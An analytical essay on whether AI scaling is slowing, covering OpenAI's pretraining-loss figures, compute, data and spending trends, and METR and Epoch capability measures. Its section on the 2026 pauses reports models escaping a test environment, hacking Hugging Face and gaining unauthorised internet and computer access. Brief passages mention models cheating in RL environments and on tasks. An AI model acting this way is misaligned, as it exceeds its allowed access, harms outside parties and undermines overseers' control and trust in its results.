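The description of GPT-5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who examined OpenAI's chart in his newsletter, thezvi. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from better training after the pretraining stage and from the move to reasoning models. He dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3. The loss then fell a long way by GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is better still.

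The sceptics relied on rumours and anonymous employees, but they were right about the main fact. Pretraining at OpenAI had stopped improving its models much by the time of the November 2024 reports, and this remained true for another year.

The earlier reports were wrong, however, if they concluded that AI models would stop improving. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that the new model scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1. On the main part of FrontierMath, the score rose from 31.0% to 40.3%, though on the hardest problems it rose only from 12.5% to 14.6%. These gains came after almost three years in which the loss had hardly changed. This is possible because a model that reasons for an hour can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered immediately, while its loss stays the same.

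The figures also show that OpenAI's models still had a good deal to gain from better pretraining in 2024. The loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 on the same test, so it could not have been close to its floor at 0.91. This rules out the strongest explanation of the stall, that models had already learned nearly everything they could from predicting the next token.

The reason the loss stayed flat is less clear. OpenAI may have tried to scale and got poor returns, or it may have stopped scaling for a while. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score similarly, and he attributes progress to later training except in the case of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. If he means that GPT-4.5 had already reached the loss of GPT-5.5, which was released after the recovery began, then the loss did fall the one time OpenAI built a much larger model in those years. Together with Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5,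 this favours the second explanation, that the public got models with flat losses because OpenAI went back to smaller ones that were cheaper to run.

The figures also don't show that compute alone ended the stall. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI's part in the work, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Hooker could accept the whole series and still argue that better methods caused most of the fall. To answer her, OpenAI would have to publish the compute used for each model, or train a model with its 2023 methods on its 2026 hardware.

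### How far the figures can be trusted

All the losses come from one test. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of the training data. Pachocki admits that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. Conversely, if OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, the drop in their loss on this test would overstate the improvement in their general ability.

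The flat stretch may be partly an effect of tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to guess. If the old tokenizer splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950, a model that scores 0.91 with the old tokenizer predicts the passage as well as one that scores 0.96 with the new one. A later model that scored 0.91 with the new tokenizer would therefore be about 5% better, but the chart would show no change. This error would exaggerate the stall, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had switched to shorter tokens.

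Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and says that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. A small test makes each model's loss less certain, but it affects comparisons between models less, because they are all tested on the same code and an unusually difficult file raises all their losses. A bias towards the newer models would be more serious, and a larger sample of the same code would not remove it.

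Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, provided a partial check when he reported a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, measured with OpenAI's test and tokenizer. That is about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one company besides OpenAI can reach a pretraining loss well below GPT-4's. But one model can't establish a trend, and Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test a special case. He suggests that companies with different tokenizers report loss per byte of text, so that token length doesn't affect the comparison.

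Anthropic and Google had not published comparable series when Mowshowitz wrote. He called on both to do so, but thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from publishing until at least mid-December because it had just sold shares to the public. Until more companies publish, the stall is established only for OpenAI. Anthropic could still have been getting gains from pretraining in the same years, as Amodei said.

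The link between loss and ability is also uncertain. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but points out that everything about the models was improving at the time, so the lower loss need not have caused the jump. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

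Even a perfect series of losses would be hard to translate into compute, because nobody knows the floor. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute to the power of one-sixth, as it does in Chinchilla's data, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to an eightfold increase in compute if the floor is 0.4 and a 53-fold increase if it is 0.6. The loss on OpenAI's code may also follow a different exponent. OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability. A second flat stretch would therefore be ambiguous, though the one before 2026 no longer is.

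### The AI100 panel's claim

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. The first of the panel's 12 conclusions, as listed in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints". The panel says these constraints are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute.

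According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel also argues that developers are running out of fresh, high-quality data and that computing power for the most advanced models has become too expensive. It expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms and longer reasoning, in models that need not be as large. Hooker was one of the panel's 12 members, and the forecast resembles her own position.

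This fits OpenAI's figures closely for 2023 to 2025, when the loss stayed flat and progress came from reasoning. It fits 2026 badly, because the loss was falling steeply in the year the report came out. The panel could hardly have taken account of figures that OpenAI published the same month as the report, and it warned readers that the report would be out of date by the time they read it.

A shortage of data could still be real. Developers may have lowered the loss by getting more out of the text they had, which would count as one of the panel's smarter algorithms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) partly supports the panel, finding that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining. It also reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several tests thanks to careful selection of its training data.

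The claim about compute is weaker. According to Stanford HAI, training compute has continued to rise, and the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Developers are still buying compute, though they may be overpaying for it. A move to inference compute would not end scaling either, since longer reasoning also uses more chips. The panel does not predict a plateau, and writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

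Constantin's headline is therefore stronger than the panel's conclusion. The wall reported in 2024 was a supposed fall in the returns from scaling, whereas a shortage of data or affordable chips would limit how much developers can scale. OpenAI's figures are evidence against a lasting fall in returns, but they do not show whether developers can find enough chips, electricity, text and money for the next hundredfold increase.

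## Can the inputs to scaling keep growing?

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The fivefold rate is the product of these three trends, so it will fall if one of them stops and the others don't speed up.

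### Training runs and chips

Training time may stop growing first. Epoch AI estimates that leading training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods could overtake them. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

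It isn't clear that the fivefold pace lasted into 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At that pace, the record should have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 by September 2026, when OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. Astra came from OpenAI's largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the run used exactly 100,000 chips, each as fast as three of Nvidia's H100s and running at 40% of top speed, it would perform about 10^27 operations in 100 days and about 2.8 × 10^27 in nine months. On these guesses, Astra kept up with the trend only if its run was exceptionally long or used many more than 100,000 chips.

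The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new chips doubles every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years. Starting from 10%, it would take a little over three.

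Leading AI developers still have some room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of these chips probably belong to other users. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than the world supply because their revenue and funding let them take a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects this to continue through 2026, but within a few years the leading developers may hold so much of the supply that their computing power can grow only as fast as manufacturers can produce chips. Manufacturers depend on high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from three companies, so a memory shortage would slow chip sales too.

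### Text and training tasks

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of how much text is left. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, gives Epoch AI's figure as about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032.

The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a more specific date. A model trained once on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion operations, or 2.7 × 10^28. That is 54 times Grok 4's compute, which developers would reach around the start of 2028 if compute kept growing fivefold a year. (If half of Grok 4's compute went to RL, the date comes about five months later.)

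Researchers disagree about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. At 100 tokens per parameter, the text would run out about a year earlier. But if developers could train on every token four times without losing anything, they could use 16 times as much compute, and the text would last until late 2029. The estimates are therefore consistent with a shortage before 2030, but the year is uncertain. Synthetic text could delay the shortage further if it became good enough to replace real text in pretraining.

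RL needs tasks instead of text. An RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a way to score the result. Developers can keep making environments, but they have to check them because a model can learn to cheat in a badly built one. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments in use for about a month, and it flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating. The supply of good tasks therefore depends partly on how fast people can review them.

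### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their capital spending, or money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. This spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, compared with about $250 billion in 2024.

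Four companies have increased their spending about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did the year before. Multiplying the two gives 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. Chip supply has therefore depended heavily on these companies' spending growth.

The companies have given only hints about their spending in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America's estimate for the largest data-centre companies goes up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). These figures would mean growth of roughly 40–60%, slower than in the previous two years. SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok,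 is an exception. It plans to raise its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

Paying for this has become harder. Free cash flow is what a company has left after running costs and capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value the day after reporting these results.

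Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Google has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it couldn't cut back quickly. But companies that used to pay for data centres out of profits now need lenders and shareholders to agree, who will want to know whether AI revenue can cover the cost.

### How long could the largest data centre keep growing?

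The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and that the largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. A simple projection shows how soon fivefold growth would run into national limits. It assumes that:

- the largest site has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, draws one gigawatt and costs $50 billion, including its chips, at the end of 2026;
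- its computing power then grows fivefold a year, because training runs have stopped getting longer;
- computing power per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, for the whole site as well as the chips;
- computing power per watt improves 1.4-fold a year;
- US electricity use stays at an average of 480 gigawatts and US GDP stays at $32 trillion.

The cost of the site, the improvement per watt and the national totals are round numbers chosen for the illustration.

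| End of year | H100-equivalents | Power | Share of US electricity | Cost | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 1 GW | 0.2% | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| 2027 | 7.5 million | 3.6 GW | 0.7% | $168 billion | 0.5% |
| 2028 | 38 million | 13 GW | 2.7% | $563 billion | 1.8% |
| 2029 | 188 million | 46 GW | 9.5% | $1.9 trillion | 5.9% |
| 2030 | 938 million | 163 GW | 34% | $6.3 trillion | 20% |

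A single site would pass 10% of US electricity use in early 2030, and its cost would pass 10% of GDP later that year. If the first site cost half as much, the cost would reach each share of GDP only about seven months later. Slower growth would cause a much longer delay. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, the site wouldn't reach 10% of US electricity use until 2033.

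Current building plans already fall short of the figures in the table. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about half of what fivefold growth requires. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be a little over twofold a year. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that wanted a much larger one by the end of 2028 would have to start about now.

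Developers can keep training runs growing faster than individual sites by training one model across several sites or by using more of each site. If Astra's chips were equivalent to 300,000 H100s, as in the guess above, its run would have used only a fifth of a site the size of Colossus 2. Using the whole site would allow one more year of fivefold growth. Training runs can therefore keep growing fivefold a year for a while even if individual sites grow more slowly, but this pace seems unlikely to last beyond 2029.

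### Getting more from the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. If a new method needs 100 units to reach a loss that used to take 300, efficiency has tripled. Better network designs, training procedures and data can all raise efficiency. AI systems that help with research might speed up these improvements.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the pace ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because researchers count different things. For example, estimates based on test scores can include improvements from RL that estimates based on pretraining loss leave out.

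Another reason is that the same improvement can be worth more in a larger model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements individually made the model less than twice as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but testing the improvements together gave only 7.9 because they partly overlapped.

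Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the transformer, the network design that current language models use in place of the older LSTM. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to much larger models and concluded that two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla's balance of data and model size, made up 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because their own models had fewer than 30 million parameters. If it is right, part of what looks like steady progress in methods comes from using those methods with more compute.

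If compute growth slows, the effect on progress depends on how fast efficiency improves. Researchers multiply compute by efficiency to get "effective compute". Suppose that each tripling of effective compute brings the same gain in capability, and that growth in actual compute drops from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency still triples every year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and progress slows by 26%. If efficiency rises 16-fold a year, progress slows by only 16%. But developers find more efficient methods by running experiments, which also take compute, so efficiency gains might slow as well.

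Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this idea. It predicts METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at a rate g, then

growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much additional experiments help research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Everything except g, the growth rate of compute, is constant, so halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. In this model, a drop from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth in compute would slow progress by 43%.

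Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They projected that models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the projected delay was seven years.

The model assumes that compute is the main limit on research. If better researchers, human or AI, could find new methods without more experiments, efficiency gains would slow less. The evidence for the model is also thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested two families of AI models, each trained by one method at several sizes. They found that time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute, with some flattening among the largest models, but they don't consider this decisive.

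### Who expects a slowdown?

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought that RL compute could still grow perhaps a hundredfold and that a batch of new chips was coming. He also allowed that new ideas might revive scaling. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is consistent with his forecast, but the main test will be whether the slowing appears from 2027 onwards.

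*Slowdown After 2028* makes a more drastic forecast. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, about when natural text runs out. The amount of scaling seen in about six years would then take 20 to 25. If growth starts at fivefold a year, it would fall to 1.5- to 1.7-fold. Better chips alone would provide almost that much, so the forecast implies that spending on training will nearly stop growing. The companies' plans for 2027 don't yet show this, but their falling cash flow makes it conceivable by the end of the decade.

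*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would stay fast even if AI investment grew no faster than the economy. Threefold gains in efficiency and 1.4-fold gains in hardware a year would still raise effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. This is a strong reply if efficiency gains can continue without more compute, but Whitfill and colleagues argue that those gains depend on it.

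Epoch AI writes on its trends page that the growth in training compute, costs and power appears "set to continue through 2030". Its other estimates are hard to reconcile with this. Training runs will probably stop getting longer around 2027, chip sales are growing half as fast as training compute, and the next record data centre is about two and a half times the size of the current one. These estimates suggest that growth in training compute is more likely to slow gradually, beginning between 2027 and 2029, to perhaps 2.5-fold a year than to continue at fivefold a year or stop suddenly. Capability would still improve, but more slowly unless efficiency gains sped up.

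### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI halted some of its training in response, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A second incident in September led to another pause. Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests, stopped part of its reinforcement learning.

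| Company | What it paused | For how long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused |

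OpenAI's first pause applied to RL, so it was narrower than headlines about the company halting its training suggested. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations while its largest run was on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its leading models 11 days later. It now trains them on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

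Some of the effects will last longer than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitors. If that applied to all of a developer's compute, it would cancel out about six weeks of growth at a rate of fivefold a year. This would be a one-time setback unless the share of compute used for monitoring kept rising.

Pauses this short would barely show in public data. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses together would have held the index back by about one point, even if all progress had stopped during them. With a six-month pause, the loss would be seven points, and a chart of scores by date would look the same as if additional compute had stopped helping for six months.

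A chart of scores against training compute would distinguish a pause from a technical limit. The curve flattens at a technical limit, because compute keeps rising while scores don't, but not during a pause, when neither rises. But outsiders rarely know how much compute a model took, so they often have to rely on the company's explanation, and a company whose models had stopped improving would have a motive to say it was delaying out of caution. OpenAI probably wasn't hiding a limit when it paused in 2026, because the pauses followed known security incidents, ended within weeks, and came in a year when its models' loss was falling steeply.

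## What do measures of capability show?

A chart of scores against compute is useful only if a given rise in the score means the same thing from one year to the next. Few tests of AI meet this condition for long, because models soon approach the maximum score. METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, are meant to cover many years on a single scale. Both follow the leading models, but METR's measure has grown exponentially, while Epoch AI's has recently risen by a roughly constant number of points a year.

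### Why test scores level off

Once AI models score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a harder one, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, points out that this leaves no long series of comparable scores from which to draw a trend line.

Progress over the same period can look different on different tests, depending on where models are on each test's S-curve. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports the best scores on three tests at the start and towards the end of 2025. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, and GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions. The last column shows how many questions the best model answered correctly for each one it got wrong.

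| Test | Around the start of 2025 | October 2025 | Gain | Correct answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 0.05 to 0.33 (×6.3) |
| FrontierMath | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 0.11 to 0.33 (×3.0) |
| GPQA Diamond | 75% | 85% | 10 points | 3.0 to 5.7 (×1.9) |

Models eliminated 40% of their remaining errors on GPQA Diamond in less than a year. Their progress seems slowest on this test, but they started at 75% and could gain at most 25 points. The last column allows for this limit, and the results still differ across the three tests because the tests cover different skills and their questions vary in difficulty.

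The same disagreement can arise over a single new model, which can look like a leap on one benchmark and a stall on another. GPT-5.2 tripled its predecessor's score on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, passing through the steep middle of the curve in one step, but gained only about two points on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

Low scores on hard problems soon go out of date. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A test of problems with known answers can't measure this kind of advance, because the maximum score is still 100%.

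Faulty tests also distort measures of capability. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real problems in software projects, and automated tests decide whether each fix works. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study that found the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. Some of these rejections may have had little to do with whether the code worked, but a score of 80% didn't mean that 80% of the fixes were ready to use.

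Tests can also reject correct answers. Suppose the answer key is wrong on one problem in ten. A perfect model would then score 90%, and progress would seem to stop there. A model could score higher only by matching the key's mistakes, for instance because it had seen the key in training. Scores that level off near the top of a test may therefore reflect a limit of the models, the test's maximum score, or errors in the test.

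### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids the ceiling by measuring how long a task can get before a model starts to fail. This requires tasks of very different lengths. According to Second Thoughts, the original collection combined three sets of tasks, ranging from 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

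METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed.

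Next, the model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run programs and see the results. Reviewers look for attempts that succeeded by cheating and correct their scores. METR then plots success against the logarithm of task length and fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

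where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The table shows two invented models with k = 1, one with a horizon of one hour and the other with a horizon of two.

| Human time for the task | Success with a one-hour horizon | Success with a two-hour horizon |
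|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 11% |

The first model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and the second's is 30 minutes. Doubling the horizon makes a moderate difference to the success rate on any one task. The rate rises by 17 percentage points on one-hour tasks and hardly changes on four-minute tasks.

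A 50% horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

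In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard itself. He argues that the main problem with these systems is reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address. The choice of standard makes a large difference for Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through these two points has k = 0.58 and reaches 95% success at tasks of about two minutes.

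Marcus is right about the level of reliability, but his objection applies less to the rate of growth. If k stays the same, the 80% horizon stays a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two double equally fast. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. Individual models can depart from this pattern. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as older models', so its improvement was mainly on longer tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

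### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR revised its measurements in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which used 228 tasks instead of 170. The table combines the revised figures with later ones. The o1 figure comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

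| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
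| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 (METR added it in May) | about 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, since METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026. In April, Lee gave GPT-5's horizon as three hours. In less than three years, the horizon grew about 200-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, an increase far larger than any such correction.

The pace depends on which years the trend line covers. METR's own estimates are below, with the yearly growth each doubling time implies.

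| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | ×3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | ×6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | ×17 |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses old figures for them in both columns.)

The horizon has therefore grown faster since 2024 than it did before. But the table also shows that the trend depends on which tasks are used. On the new tasks, METR's estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, while its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. The implied doubling time between these two models fell from about 5.6 months to about five, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

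The human times are another source of error. Nathan Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could matter. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and taking them into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, because people who fail would generally have needed longer. An error as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

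If every estimate of how long a task takes people is wrong by the same factor, every time horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time stays the same. So Witkin's complaint is a better reason to doubt the "12 hours" figure than to doubt the trend.

An error that grows with task length would change the measured doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out. METR might have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If an ordinary professional would take one hour on a task recorded as one hour, but 15 hours on a task recorded as ten, a measured doubling time of four months would really be about 3.4 months. Correcting this error would therefore make progress look faster.

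A more basic problem with the newest figures is that METR has too few hard tasks. It can locate the 50% point only if it has tasks on both sides of it, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest available. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

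So METR's test had also begun to saturate. A percentage score flattens near its maximum, but the estimated horizon can rise sharply because the test has too few difficult tasks to constrain it. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

Even so, horizons grew faster in early 2026 than Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected. In January, she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would stay below about 15. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and in March she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The essay *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The figures to May show no sign of this, but they are too imprecise to rule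 out a modest slowdown.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded to saturation with a new set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker where a task called for judgment.

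This is useful evidence against a plateau in late 2026, because a model can no longer reach the top of the scale by finishing tasks of a day or two. But the human times are still uncertain, even with the new tasks. If three people each spent 40 hours on one task at $150 an hour, METR would pay $18,000 for a single point on the chart, and some of them might fail the task. As tasks get longer, METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would take.

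### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index solves the problem of incomparable tests in another way. It estimates one score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, so a new test can join the scale as an old one saturates. The standard technique for this comes from school and university examinations and is called item response theory. In a simple version, a model with capability C gets the following score on a test of difficulty D:

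score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter a sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A statistical program finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

Two tests can be compared through the models that have taken both. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one, and both tests have the same a. The program calculates that the new test is much harder. If a later model then scores 50% on the new test, the program can estimate how much more capable it is, even if that model never takes the old test. On the old test, the improvement would have raised the score only from 90% to about 99%.

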